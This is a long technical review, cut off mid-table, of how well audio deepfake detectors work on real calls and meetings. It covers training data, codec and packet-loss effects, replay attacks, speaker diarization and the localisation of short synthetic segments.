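Outdated generators are another cause. Selvarajan and colleagues note that the 2019 competition's synthetic speech came from systems built in 2018 or earlier, which predate tools that can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. But newer training data alone is not enough. In Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, published in June 2026, two downloadable models trained on ASVspoof 5 scored 57% and 48%, no better than the models trained on 2019 data.

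The range of material in training appears to matter more than its age. The strongest evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who kept the design of their detector fixed and changed only how they trained it. They began by merging 14 datasets of synthetic speech and then added one improvement after another:

| Training | Pooled EER on 14 test sets | EER on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 merged datasets | 7.2% | 19.7% |
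| Plus equal weight for each generator and source | 6.5% | 17.8% |
| Plus five more collections of genuine speech | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Plus RawBoost, a standard way of distorting training clips | 5.9% | 17.8% |
| Plus eight kinds of distortion instead of RawBoost alone | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The last step, which randomly applies echo, background noise, packet loss and nine codecs to the training clips, made by far the largest difference. Part of the gain on ASVspoof 5 may come from matching the test, because Opus, Speex, MP3, AAC and the neural codec Encodec are in both the training mix and the test conditions. Ten of the 14 test sets also come from collections whose training portions Lin and colleagues used. But Teffic-Audio had an EER of only 1.3% on In-the-Wild and 0.3% on SONAR, neither of which was in its training data, so it has learned more than features specific to its training datasets.

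The classifier matters much less. *DeepFense*, a 2026 comparison of detector designs, found that its effect is negligible, while the choice of pretrained speech model is the most important factor and the training data also has a large effect. Lin and colleagues found a larger effect from the part that summarises the features. Replacing it with plain averaging raised the pooled EER from 1.5% to 2.3%. Their training recipe had a much larger effect, cutting the pooled EER of the old AASIST design from 33% to 16%, and a small pretrained model trained with it beat much larger ones trained without it. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* similarly reports that training on realistic examples, recorded through telephone networks, improved accuracy more than using a larger model did.

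Even varied training data may not prepare a detector for the speech that circulates online. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 28 hours of genuine and synthetic speech of 180 public figures, in 14 languages, from seven social media platforms. All eleven detectors they tested had EERs between 40% and 50%. The one built like the detector of Tak and colleagues had an EER of 0.15% on ASVspoof 2019, 7% on In-the-Wild and 49% on these recordings.

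Li and colleagues then trained the same design on each of eight datasets. Its EER on the social media clips ranged from 49% after training on ASVspoof 2019 to 28% after training on SpoofCeleb, a large collection based on celebrity recordings. Even 28% would be too high for use on a call.

This test has weaknesses too. Li and colleagues had no certain way to identify synthetic speech, so they relied on videos labelled as AI-generated and on statements that the speaker clearly would not have made. They excluded doubtful cases, but some clips are probably still mislabelled. The platforms also differed, with YouTube supplying mostly genuine segments (5,948, against 531 synthetic) and Douyin mostly synthetic ones (1,149, against 182 genuine). A detector that reacts to a platform's compression could easily mistake genuine clips for synthetic ones and vice versa, which may be why one detector had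 an EER of 80% on the French clips. The leading commercial systems didn't take part, so it is unknown whether they would do much better.

Published scores for one of the detectors, XLSR+SLS, also differ widely. Li and colleagues report an EER of 40% for it on ASVspoof 2019, whereas Dowerah and colleagues report 0.23% for a detector of the same name on the same test. Perhaps the groups used different trained copies or prepared the audio differently. Whatever the reason, a published score applies to specific model weights run in a specific way.

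### What a clip score predicts

A poor score on recorded clips is fairly reliable evidence that a detector will also do poorly on calls, where the audio is harder to classify. The detectors trained only on 2019 data failed on RADAR 2026, on social media clips and in the Podonos test, and there is little reason to expect better from them on calls.

A good score mainly predicts how well a detector handles a few seconds of clear speech by one person, made by a generator like those in the detector's training data. It is useful for checking a saved voicemail but a much weaker guide to performance in a long conversation. SAFE, RADAR 2026 and the Podonos test took their synthetic speech from text-to-speech systems, so none measures how well a detector catches an impostor who converts his own voice as he talks. ASVspoof 5 includes voice conversion, but it uses pre-made clips of read speech.

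Small differences near the top of a leaderboard predict very little about performance on other audio. Selvarajan and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0.02% to 0.20% for the ARCAS error rate, but this accounts only for chance variation in sampling 4,524 clips of this kind, not for different kinds of clips. Of the four leading systems, Hiya's detector has the lowest EER on In-the-Wild, at 0.7%, and the highest on a test set from the 2022 Audio Deepfake Detection challenge, at 12%. Lin and colleagues describe the 2022 set as one of the most sensitive to compression and channel changes, so someone choosing a detector for calls should probably give results on it more weight than the overall ranking.

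Even the vendors acknowledge some of these gaps. Modulate, which ranks second on Speech DF Arena, lists on its *deepfake detection* page things that the leaderboard doesn't measure: detection while the audio is still arriving, complete narrowband phone calls, and sounds such as hold music and ringing. It advises customers to set the threshold using their own labelled recordings, and Podonos recommends trying detectors on a representative sample of one's own traffic.

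That trial is more useful than any published ranking, provided the vendor fixes the threshold before seeing the results and nobody discards the clips that the system declines to classify. It also needs many genuine recordings. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 independent genuine clips, its true false alarm rate could still be about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1%, the figure reported for ARCAS, would take about 3,000 such clips with no false alarms.

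## What phone and meeting software do to the evidence

Phone and meeting software changes the sound several times on its way to the listener. Each change can erase traces of synthesis or leave marks on genuine speech that a detector mistakes for synthesis. Anyone testing a detector on their own traffic should therefore record at the receiving end of real calls.

Some researchers simulate these changes, as the organisers of SAFE and RADAR 2026 did. They can test one stage at a time on thousands of clips, but they miss any change they didn't think to model. Others send audio through real phones and apps, which captures every change but seldom shows which stage caused the damage. Most of what researchers know about individual stages therefore comes from simulation. Two studies of real transmission, RTCFake and a Microsoft study of bank calls, measure the stages' combined effect.

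### Getting the voice into the call

A synthetic voice can enter a call by direct injection, where the audio goes into the device or app electronically, or by playback, where a loudspeaker plays it near the microphone.

Synthetic speech injected directly into the call software arrives almost exactly as the generator made it. Playing it through a loudspeaker into a microphone adds the sound of the loudspeaker, the echo of the room and the noise of the microphone, which can cover faint traces of synthesis. Playback also makes synthetic speech more like the genuine speech on a call, which has usually travelled through a room to a microphone too.

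Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*. They played and re-recorded speech from four text-to-speech systems, in six languages, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. Of the six openly available detectors they tested, the best uses the same design as Tak and colleagues' detector, and its EER rose from 4.7% to 18.2%.

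Designing detectors for replayed speech can recover some of this loss. The detector in *ReplayFactor* (2026) had an EER of 3.05% on a test from EchoFake, a collection that includes replayed speech, compared with 11.86% for the baseline from the original EchoFake study. Neither experiment put the re-recorded speech through a call.

### Clean-up on the speaker's device

Phone and meeting apps process the microphone signal before they send it. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Frequency Consistency Learning for Robust Speech Deepfake Detection*, describe the usual order:

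1. Echo cancellation removes the other person's voice, which the microphone picks up from the loudspeaker.
2. Noise suppression reduces background sound.
3. Automatic gain control evens out the volume.
4. Voice activity detection finds the stretches that contain speech, so that the app doesn't have to transmit silence.

Four processing steps in phone and meeting software can erase evidence that a voice is synthetic. Echo cancellation sometimes cuts out parts of the speech. Noise suppression removes weak high-frequency sound, where a waveform generator may have left errors. Gain control flattens the natural rise and fall in loudness, and voice activity detection removes the pauses that some detectors depend on.

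Phone and meeting software also processes genuine speech, which can come out with abrupt gaps, broken harmonics and unusually clean silence. AASIST treats such silence as a sign of synthesis, so effective noise suppression could plausibly cause false alarms.

Xue, Huang and colleagues measured the combined effect by adding echo and noise to the ASVspoof 2019 test clips and running them through the processing modules of WebRTC, widely used open-source software for internet calls. All seven existing detectors they tested performed worse on the resulting audio. The table gives the EERs of two of them after each step, along with those of the team's own detector, which was trained on processed audio.

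| Cumulative step | AASIST | Design of Tak and colleagues | Trained on processed audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Echo added | 10.2% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Echo cancellation | 5.2% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Noise added | 17.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Noise suppression | 15.2% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| Gain control | 43.6% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Silence removal | 47.1% | 22.2% | 9.8% |

Noise suppression did no harm here and undid a little of the damage from the noise. Gain control and silence removal hurt the existing detectors much more. Each module did fairly little damage alone, but the full sequence did far more than the sum of the separate effects. One likely reason is that gain control amplifies distortion from the earlier stages.

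The echo in this simulation may exaggerate the problem. According to the published formula, the test clips contain a delayed copy of the speaker's own voice. On a real call, the echo is mostly the other person's voice, which is easier to remove without damaging the speech. However, the simulation also leaves out codecs and packet loss, which would damage the speech further.

Training on processed audio helps, but the results depend on the method. Adding processed clips to the training data cut the final EER of the Tak design from 22.2% to 17.4%. Training on processed clips alone lowered it to 11.8%, but raised the EER on clean clips from 0.2% to 7.1%. The best results, in the last column of the table, came from training the detector on both versions of each clip and penalising it when its internal features differed between the two.

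### Background noise

People often make calls from offices, cars and streets. In *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay mixed recorded noise from places like these into ASVspoof 2021 clips, at signal-to-noise ratios from 35 dB (almost clean) down to −5 dB. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB the two are equal.

The detectors often mistook noisy genuine speech for noisy synthetic speech, especially when the researchers trained only the classifier and left the pretrained speech model unchanged. These errors were concentrated at signal-to-noise ratios of 5 dB and below, where noise can mask the parts of the signal that normally contain the evidence. Training the whole detector on noisy clips lowered the equal error rate by about 10 to 15 percentage points between 10 dB and 0 dB.

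This experiment added noise but didn't then try to remove it, as call software normally does. *AUDDT* makes the same criticism of tests that only apply codecs, since meeting audio often also goes through real-time noise removal. The evidence on whether noise removal helps or hurts detection is mixed. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) ran degraded clips through Adobe's commercial speech enhancer before passing them to detectors, which made the detectors significantly more robust, particularly to noise and MP3 compression. But *AUDDT* found that its detector tended to mistake traces of enhancement for signs of a deepfake.

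These results can both be right, because enhancing a noisy clip removes noise that was confusing the detector, while a clean clip has no such noise to remove and enhancement can only add new traces. If so, noise suppression would be most likely to cause false alarms for people calling from quiet rooms, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### The codec

Phone networks remove part of the frequency range of speech before compressing it. The phone versions of the Podonos test, which Selvarajan and colleagues describe, keep 300 to 3,400 Hz for older narrowband calls and 50 to 7,000 Hz for 4G and 5G calls. A narrowband call therefore removes any trace of synthesis above 3,400 Hz, a serious loss for detectors that depend on the highest frequencies, as Cuccovillo and colleagues found many do.

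Within the remaining range, the codec keeps what listeners need to understand the words and discards much of the fine detail. As a result, a detector can mistake human speech for synthetic speech. In the recordings Staněk and colleagues examined, most of the confident errors shared by all three detectors involved aggressive compression. The detectors normally relied on different evidence, but on heavily compressed clips they all responded to codec artifacts, so combining several detectors may not help much with such audio.

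Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, simulated six codecs used for mobile and internet calls. Compression alone, with no data lost in transmission, raised the equal error rate of three older detectors by an average of 5.3 percentage points.

Heavier compression can sharply increase detection errors. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, applied MP3, AAC and Opus at several bitrates. One large detector's EER on the In-the-Wild test set was 1.3% on the original clips, 1.7% at 24 kilobits per second and 6.2% at 12. On another test set, Fake-or-Real, its EER under the same three conditions was 1.0%, 9.8% and 35.7%. A meeting app that lowers its bitrate when the connection is poor could therefore make a detector much less reliable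 partway through a call.

Neural codecs cause more trouble because detectors often learn to treat their marks as signs of synthetic speech. Many speech generators rely on these codecs, so developers often pass genuine speech through them, label the result synthetic and train detectors on it. This gives developers a large supply of imitation fakes, but the detectors can then mistake genuine speech for synthetic if call software uses a neural codec.

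Abdullah and colleagues tested this by running both genuine and synthetic clips through seven neural codecs. The large detector just mentioned had been trained in this way, but its EER on Fake-or-Real rose from 1.0% to an average of 51.2%, no better than guessing. They report only EERs, which don't distinguish false alarms from misses, but the increase is probably due to false alarms on genuine speech.

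To make detection more robust to compression, Abdullah and colleagues trained a new detector on pairs of original and compressed clips. Its average EER under neural compression was 12.8%, compared with 28.7% for the existing detectors. However, its EER on the original In-the-Wild clips was 18.0%, compared with 8.3% for the same design without this training. That is a large increase in errors for protection against codecs that most calls don't yet use. The researchers cite Google's Lyra as a neural codec made for very slow connections, but it wasn't one of the seven they tested.

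### Lost packets and concealment

Call software sends speech over the internet in small packets, and some arrive too late to play or not at all. The receiving software fills the gap with substitute audio, a process called packet loss concealment. Any evidence in the lost packet is gone, and the substitute audio smooths over the join.

Call software may fill the gaps left by lost packets with synthetic speech. *Real-Time Packet Loss Concealment With Mixed Generative and Predictive Model* (2022) describes a method in which one model predicts how the sound should continue and a neural vocoder then generates the missing audio. With software like this, a real person's call over a bad connection contains fragments of synthetic speech. A detector that labels the speaker as fake because of those fragments is wrong, even though the fragments are synthetic.

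Detectors can be trained to cope with lost packets. The group behind the six-codec simulation trained detectors on 1.8 million compressed clips with simulated packet loss of up to 20% (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection*). After this training, AASIST had an EER of 0.26% on compressed clips with no packet loss and 0.77% with 20% loss. The group's own best detector stayed at or below 0.34% throughout.

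Error rates on real calls are likely to be far higher than these. The test clips came from the same collections as the training clips, so the results show that a detector can adapt to packet loss, but not that it can also recognise a generator it wasn't trained on. When the group trained detectors without three of the codecs and the two highest loss rates and then tested on them, the EER was between 2.4% and 10.3%, depending on the detector's acoustic features.

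Detection in the simulation also varied by codec, working best with Opus and worst with Speex and with EVS, a codec for 4G and 5G calls. The researchers suspect that Speex, EVS and their concealment methods smooth away small irregularities that would reveal synthetic speech. They acknowledge that their simulation omits jitter (uneven packet arrival), echo and the sound of loudspeakers, among other things.

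### At the listener's end

The receiving software decodes the speech and may process it again. It can apply gain control, as can the speaker's device. Staněk and colleagues ran a similar operation on the ASVspoof 5 test clips, reducing the loudest parts and then raising the overall volume. At the original thresholds, false alarm rates rose from 4.1% to 8.4% for AASIST, from 5.3% to 11.9% for CA-MHFA and from 4.0% to 9.8% for SLS, while miss rates barely changed. The researchers meant to imitate compression artefacts, but automatic gain control flattens loudness in a similar way and could well have the same effect.

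Some software also performs bandwidth extension, which generates plausible high frequencies to replace those the speech has lost, so that a narrowband call sounds fuller. This can't restore any traces of synthesis that the phone network removed. It also makes genuine speech partly synthetic, since only the lower frequencies still come from the person. None of the simulations described above includes this stage, so its effect on false alarms is unknown.

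### RTCFake: 600 hours through seven apps

Xue and colleagues built the RTCFake dataset to measure the combined effect of all these stages in software whose processing is secret. They collected genuine speech from two existing collections, one of English audiobook readings and one of Chinese speech recorded with presentation slides, and added synthetic speech made in advance. They sent the clips from one computer to another through Zoom, WeChat, QQ, DingTalk, Lark, VooV or Telegram and recorded them on arrival. The full dataset has about 600 hours of audio from 307 speakers, and most clips exist in both an original and a transmitted version.

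They first trained the design of Tak and colleagues separately on each of eight public datasets. On RTCFake, the resulting detectors had EERs of about 34% to 50%. Their EERs were 30% to 51% on the clips that had never gone through an app, so transmission isn't the main reason for the errors. The detectors were probably failing on newer generators and unfamiliar recordings, as detectors did on the social media clips of Li and colleagues.

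The effect of transmission is much clearer when the training data matches the test. When Xue and colleagues trained the same design on their own original clips, its EER rose from 5.42% on original test clips to 6.8% on Zoom, about 13% on WeChat and DingTalk, between 16% and 17% on VooV and Lark, 19.1% on Telegram and 20.4% on QQ. A result for "meeting software" may therefore be a poor guide to the app a particular company uses. The study did not include Microsoft Teams or Google Meet.

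Training on transmitted clips reduced the gap, but it made the detector worse on the originals:

| Training audio | EER on original clips | EER on transmitted clips |
|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 5.42% | 13.79% |
| Transmitted clips | 9.57% | 8.35% |
| Both | 6.09% | 8.57% |
| Both, with the phoneme-level loss | 4.84% | 6.77% |

The method in the last row relies on call software being designed to keep words intelligible. A phoneme is a single speech sound, such as the "s" in "sun", and usually lasts for several of the detector's 20-millisecond frames. Transmission can change individual frames considerably while the phoneme stays recognisable. Xue and colleagues compared the features of clips before and after transmission and found that phoneme-level features were more similar, and more consistently so, than frame-level ones. The two kinds of features came from different pretrained models,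 which may account for part of the difference.

During training, a separate phoneme recogniser marks where each phoneme starts and ends. The features of all the frames in a phoneme are then averaged:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{|f_k|} \sum_{t \in f_k} h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the row of features for frame $t$, $f_k$ is the set of frames in phoneme $k$, and $|f_k|$ is the number of those frames. This gives one set of averages for the original clip, $p^{(a)}$, and another for the transmitted clip, $p^{(b)}$. The consistency loss is the mean squared difference between them:

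$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pcl}} = \text{MSE}\left(p^{(a)}, p^{(b)}\right)$$

The full training objective adds this to the ordinary classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$, which is high when the detector gives a clip the wrong label with confidence:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}^{(a)} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}^{(b)}\right) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pcl}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts compared with correct labels.

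To see the effect of averaging, suppose that one feature has the values 4, 6, 5 and 5 over the four frames of a phoneme, and 6, 4, 6 and 5 after transmission. The frame-by-frame mean squared difference is (4 + 4 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 2.25. The changes mostly cancel out in the phoneme averages, which are 5 and 5.25, so their squared difference is only about 0.06. If transmission had raised all four values by 2, both methods would give a penalty of 4. The loss therefore mainly discourages features that shift for a whole phoneme when the clip goes through an app.

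The detector still classifies clips using the individual frames. When Xue and colleagues had it classify phoneme averages instead, the overall EER rose from 5.81% to 7.52%, which suggests that the detail within frames contains useful evidence. Applying the consistency penalty to frames instead of phonemes also raised the EER, to 6.55%, perhaps because the detector then discards too much of that detail.

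The training data included only clips sent through Zoom and QQ, so results on the other apps show whether the method works on unfamiliar software. Adding the phoneme-level loss to mixed training lowered the EER from 12.2% to 8.8% on Telegram and from 11.7% to 10.2% on VooV.

Even with the phoneme-level loss, noise raised the EER from 3.9% on clips without added noise to 9.3% in a café, 11.0% in an office, 13.1% in rain and 13.4% with echo. These figures are averages over original and transmitted clips.

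RTCFake uses real transmission but not real conversations. The genuine speech is read or prepared, and the clips went straight into the apps, bypassing the microphone and the room. Nobody talks back, so the echo cancellers have little to remove. Xue and colleagues also used speech recognition to discard transmitted clips whose words no longer matched the transcript, which probably removed some of the worst-damaged audio.

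### Microsoft's role-played bank calls

In *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), Microsoft researchers studied phone calls to a bank. They recruited 80 people to play both honest customers and fraudsters, gave them scripts and asked them to improvise the rest of their conversations with call centre agents. Those playing fraudsters chose their own text-to-speech tools and either injected the synthetic voice into the call or played it through a loudspeaker. The participants were in several parts of the world and between them used at least 16 types of phone and ten speech generators.

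The calls yielded 2,263 segments of up to 20 seconds of net speech: 1,143 genuine, 295 injected fakes and 825 played-back fakes. The researchers used none of them for training, so the segments test how well a detector works on new callers, phones and rooms.

The team used three kinds of training data. The first was public benchmarks and clean synthetic speech made for the study. The second was about 70,000 clips of that synthetic speech sent through phone calls to a staged call centre, using two smartphones and both injection and playback. The third was a large set of genuine recordings passed through neural vocoders and codecs to serve as imitation fakes. The team trained three detectors on different combinations of this data and measured the share of fakes each one missed at a 1% false alarm rate.

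When trained only on the first kind of data, all three did much worse on the role-played calls than on the benchmarks. Adding the clips sent through phones helped more on these calls than adding the much larger set of imitation fakes, and training on everything generally worked best. The best all-round system then caught 88.2% of the injected fakes and 76.3% of the played-back ones. Each figure is an average of six decisions, made after 2 to 15 seconds of net speech.

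After the same training, a much smaller detector, with 3.6 million parameters instead of 318 million, caught 89.4% of the injected fakes but did less well on played-back ones. According to the abstract, the training method improved accuracy by 39% in laboratory tests and 57% on the real-world calls. These figures are apparently relative cuts in the miss rate, since misses on the pooled benchmarks fell from 25.2% to 15.3%, a 39% drop.

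The team also removed two sources of evidence that phone calls tend to destroy, by converting all audio to the narrow frequency range of a traditional phone line and cutting out the silences. This probably made the detectors score worse on old benchmarks. The best system had an EER of 5.1% on ASVspoof 2019, where many detectors score below 1%. The researchers argue that those detectors exploit shortcuts, and they accept a higher error rate in the laboratory in return for better results on calls.

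In the training data, every clip played through a loudspeaker was synthetic, so a detector could learn to treat the sound of a loudspeaker as evidence of fraud. That would work well in this test, where all the played-back voices were fake, but it could cause false alarms when a customer holds up a second phone so that a relative can speak to the bank. The imitation fakes carry the risk that Abdullah and colleagues describe, although it matters little as long as phone networks use conventional codecs.

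The test is also small for such a strict false alarm rate. One percent of 1,143 genuine segments is about 11, so a handful of unusual callers could move the threshold and noticeably change the detection rates. Many segments come from the same 80 people, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The researchers also probably set the threshold using the test segments, as is usual for this measure.

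RTCFake uses real meeting software and has far more audio than the Microsoft calls, but its speech is read or prepared. The Microsoft calls have improvised conversation, real rooms and many kinds of phone, but no meeting apps. The Microsoft fakes all came from text-to-speech, and neither study tests live voice conversion.

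## Finding the synthetic voice among several speakers

RTCFake and most earlier benchmarks give a detector one voice at a time. In a meeting, someone also has to work out whose voice the detector is scoring. The difficulty depends mostly on where in the call's audio path the detector runs, because some positions provide a separate stream for each participant and others provide only a mix of everyone.

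### Where the detector runs

| Position | Audio available there | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's device | The other participants, usually already mixed, plus the user's own microphone | The device must let the detector capture call audio |
| Meeting platform | One stream per account, or a mix | End-to-end encryption |
| Meeting bot (software that joins as a participant) | A mix or separate streams, depending on the platform | End-to-end encryption; the host must admit it |
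| Contact centre | Usually customer and agent separately | Covers only that centre's calls |
| Phone carrier | Each direction of a phone call | Doesn't cover calls made through internet apps |

The meeting platform is best placed to separate the speakers. Since June 2025, Zoom has let apps receive audio directly from its servers, without a bot in the meeting. According to Zoom's *Handling media data*, an app can get either one merged stream or a stream for each participant, labelled with an identifier, a username and the time. The audio arrives uncompressed, but it has already passed through the speaker's device and the codec, so the damage described in the last section remains. When someone mutes their microphone, their stream stops, and Zoom suggests that apps insert silence where they need it. A detector should skip that silence because it could cause false alarms.

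Microsoft planned to let outside companies' deepfake detectors work in Teams meetings from November 2026, according to *Microsoft Teams Is Getting a New Way to Spot Deepfake Impostors* (Abdullahi, 2026) and *Microsoft Teams will soon be able to spot third-party deepfakes* (Hale, 2026). *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are adding continuous checks to calls.

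Contact centres have an easier problem because a call normally has two parties and the centre knows which one is its employee. Zoom also offers its contact-centre customers a separate stream for each party. A bank can then score only the customer's side, which avoids alarms about agents whose accents the centre has altered.

End-to-end encryption rules out most of these positions. In an ordinary Zoom meeting, the company's server generates the encryption keys. When users turn on end-to-end encryption, only the participants have the keys and the servers relay data they can't decrypt (Zoom, 2020), so a detector on the platform has nothing to analyse. Such meetings also exclude phone callers, web browsers and third-party software built with Zoom's developer kit, according to Western University's *End to End Encryption (E2EE)*, so bots built with the kit can't join. End-to-end encrypted Teams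 meetings don't support recording, live captions, transcription or phone access (Microsoft's *Use end-to-end encryption for Teams meetings*).

The detector can then run only on the participant's own device, where the app has to decrypt the audio to play it. A company that encrypts its most sensitive meetings this way may be disabling its detector on the calls an impostor would most want to join.

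Even without encryption, a single account's stream can contain several voices. Colleagues around a conference-room microphone share an account, as did all the impersonated officials in the fake Singapore cabinet meeting. A detector on the platform therefore still needs to check how many voices each stream contains.

### Separating a mix into speakers

A detector that has only mixed audio needs several more steps before it can accuse anyone:

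1. **Find the speech** and discard silence, ringing and hold music.
2. **Diarize it**, grouping the speech under labels such as "speaker 1" and "speaker 2".
3. **Handle overlap**, the moments when two or more people talk at once.
4. **Score each speaker's windows** with the detector.
5. **Report who and when**, by matching "speaker 2" to a participant and turning the window scores into start and end times.

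The second and third steps cause a lot of trouble in ordinary meetings, even when every voice is genuine. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested diarization tools on 129 office meetings with three to seven people each, using a single recording from a device in the room. About 30% of the speech overlapped. They then added noise to the same recordings, and also tested the tools on two long dinner parties. The table gives the share of overlapping speech that four tools failed to mark as overlapping:

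| Tool | Office meetings | Same meetings with added noise | Dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiariZen md | 20% | 45% | 74% |
| DiariZen md-v2 | 22% | 47% | 76% |
| pyannote Precision-2 | 32% | 46% | 75% |
| pyannote Community-1 | 48% | 60% | 80% |

When people in the office meetings talked over each other, the tools rarely missed the speech entirely. They usually detected one speaker and attributed the whole stretch to that person. If an impostor talks over a genuine participant, the detector may therefore receive both voices in one window, labeled as one speaker.

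Transcription services that attach speaker names to words are worse for this purpose. The versions from ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI and Deepgram that the team tested give each word exactly one speaker, so their output can't show overlap. OpenAI's service labels longer segments and marked about 0.1% of the overlap. These services may well detect more internally, but a detector built on their output can't identify which stretches contain overlapping voices.

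Diarization can also put two people in one group. With DiariZen md-v2, 96% of the speech in a typical group came from its main speaker, and 91% with noise. For Deepgram's Nova-3, the figures were 90% and 79%. Merging two people is probably worse for detection than splitting one person into two. A split leaves less net speech to score for each half, but a merger can hide an impostor's windows among those of a colleague who talks more.

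These figures are for a microphone in a room. A mix that meeting software makes from several headsets should be easier, because each microphone is close to one mouth. But the tools worked on saved recordings, and a live system has to label speech without the audio that follows.

### What to do with overlapping speech

Once a tool has found an overlap, it can discard that stretch, keep the mixture, or use a source-separation model to split it into one track per voice. Vispute and colleagues compared these options for transcription on 20 of the meetings. The word error rate, which counted words credited to the wrong person as errors, was 34% with separation, 43% with the mixture kept, and 55% with the overlap discarded.

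A synthetic-voice detector may do better to discard overlapping speech than to separate it. *ToolDF* (2026) cites earlier work on fake singing, which found that separating a voice from the music can add artefacts that obscure the traces of synthesis. A separation model also rebuilds the sound of a genuine voice, so it could cause false alarms in the same way as speech enhancement. The main drawback of discarding overlap is that it loses words, which matters for a transcript but hardly for a detector, since a detector only needs enough of each person's speech to judge the voice. Most people on a call talk alone at some point, though a short or chaotic call may leave little clean speech.

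### How a short fake disappears in the average

Suppose a call lasts 60 seconds and three of those seconds are synthetic. A detector scores two-second windows and moves forward one second at a time, which gives

$$\left\lfloor \frac{60 - 2}{1} \right\rfloor + 1 = 59 \text{ windows.}$$

If the synthetic speech runs from second 30 to second 33, only four windows touch it. Those starting at seconds 30 and 31 are entirely synthetic, while those starting at 29 and 32 are half synthetic. Assume that the detector works perfectly and gives genuine windows a score of 0.1, synthetic ones 0.9 and half-synthetic ones 0.5. The average for the call is then

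$$\frac{55 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.5}{59} = \frac{8.3}{59} \approx 0.14.$$

A completely genuine call would score 0.10. Real scores vary so much from call to call that no sensible threshold on the average could separate the two.

Diarization reduces this dilution. If the three synthetic seconds fall in the middle of one person's 15-second turn, averaging only that turn's 14 windows gives a score of 0.27. If a separate impostor spoke only those three seconds, the four windows average 0.70. Using the highest window score instead of the average avoids dilution, but then one odd window of genuine speech is enough to raise a false alarm, and every extra participant adds more windows that could be odd.

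Dilution helps an impostor who says little, as he might in a call that only confirms an earlier message, or who plays genuine recordings of his target and synthesises only the sentence about the payment. It doesn't protect one who speaks for most of a meeting, like the fake executive at Arup.

### Locating the synthetic seconds

A detector can report the times at which speech seems synthetic instead of giving one score for the whole call. Roy (2026), in *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations*, does this with existing detectors, without further training. His system uses the same 59 windows as the example above and combines their scores into a timeline with ten points per second. It smooths the timeline and decides where each synthetic stretch starts and ends. It doesn't diarize, so it doesn't identify which speaker is synthetic.

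The last step uses a hysteresis decoder, which switches to "synthetic" when the score reaches 0.55 and back to "genuine" only when the score falls below 0.35. Between the two thresholds, it keeps its previous answer. If the scores over a synthetic sentence are 0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, a single threshold at 0.55 would produce two separate fragments, while the decoder produces one stretch from the first 0.6 to the 0.4. The system then drops any stretch shorter than two seconds and joins stretches less than 1.5 seconds apart.

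In the dilution example, averaging the scores of the windows that cover each moment gives a timeline score of 0.3 in the second before the synthetic speech, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7 during it, and 0.3 in the second after. The decoder would flag exactly the three synthetic seconds, even though the call's average score is 0.14.

Roy measures success mainly by temporal overlap:

$$\text{temporal overlap} = \frac{\text{seconds that are synthetic and flagged}}{\text{seconds that are synthetic or flagged (or both)}}$$

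If the synthetic speech runs from second 20 to second 30 and the system flags seconds 22 to 33, the two intervals share 8 of the 13 seconds they cover together, an overlap of about 0.62. Two other measures separate missed synthetic speech from false alarms. Here the system found 80% of the synthetic seconds and, if the call lasts one minute, wrongly flagged 3 of the 50 genuine seconds, or 6%.

### Results on stitched conversations and real meetings

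Roy built each of 180 one-minute conversations by joining four clips of 12 to 18 seconds from ASVspoof 5, each with a different speaker. He then passed each conversation through one of seven codecs. Some conversations were all genuine, some were all synthetic, and the rest had synthetic turns in the middle or alternating with genuine ones. He used 54 conversations to choose the settings and the other 126 for testing.

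With DF Arena 1B, the best of three detectors, the system found 95% of the synthetic seconds and reached a temporal overlap of 0.90. A wav2vec 2.0 detector reached 0.64. AASIST reached 0.49 and flagged nearly everything as synthetic, because it takes a longer input and the system had to repeat each two-second window to fill it. The choice of detector mattered far more than the choice of decoder. A decoder with one threshold fitted to labelled data did as well as one with two thresholds, with an overlap of 0.895 against 0.893.

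The false alarm rate for the whole test was 28%, but this is mostly an artefact of including the all-synthetic conversations. The rate was 0% in the all-genuine conversations, 6% where synthetic turns came in the middle and 10% where they alternated. The all-synthetic conversations contain only stray moments that count as genuine, at the joins between clips, and the system flags almost all of them. If their false alarm rate is taken as about 100%, the average of the four patterns is 29%. In his abstract, Roy attributes the high rate to the detector, but he also found that perfect window scores still produced a rate of 27%, so the detector can't be the main cause.

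The boundaries were much less accurate than you would expect from the overlap. When a flagged stretch matched an actual synthetic one, its start and end times were off by 3.5 seconds on average. That is accurate enough to tell someone which part of a call to listen to again, but not which words were synthetic.

Roy then tried the system, with its settings unchanged, on AMI, a collection of real meetings with natural pauses, turn-taking and overlapping speech. He took 40 one-minute excerpts and made a second version of each, replacing about three seconds of one person's speech with a clone of that person's voice made with the text-to-speech system F5-TTS.

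| | DF Arena 1B | wav2vec 2.0 detector |
|---|---|---|
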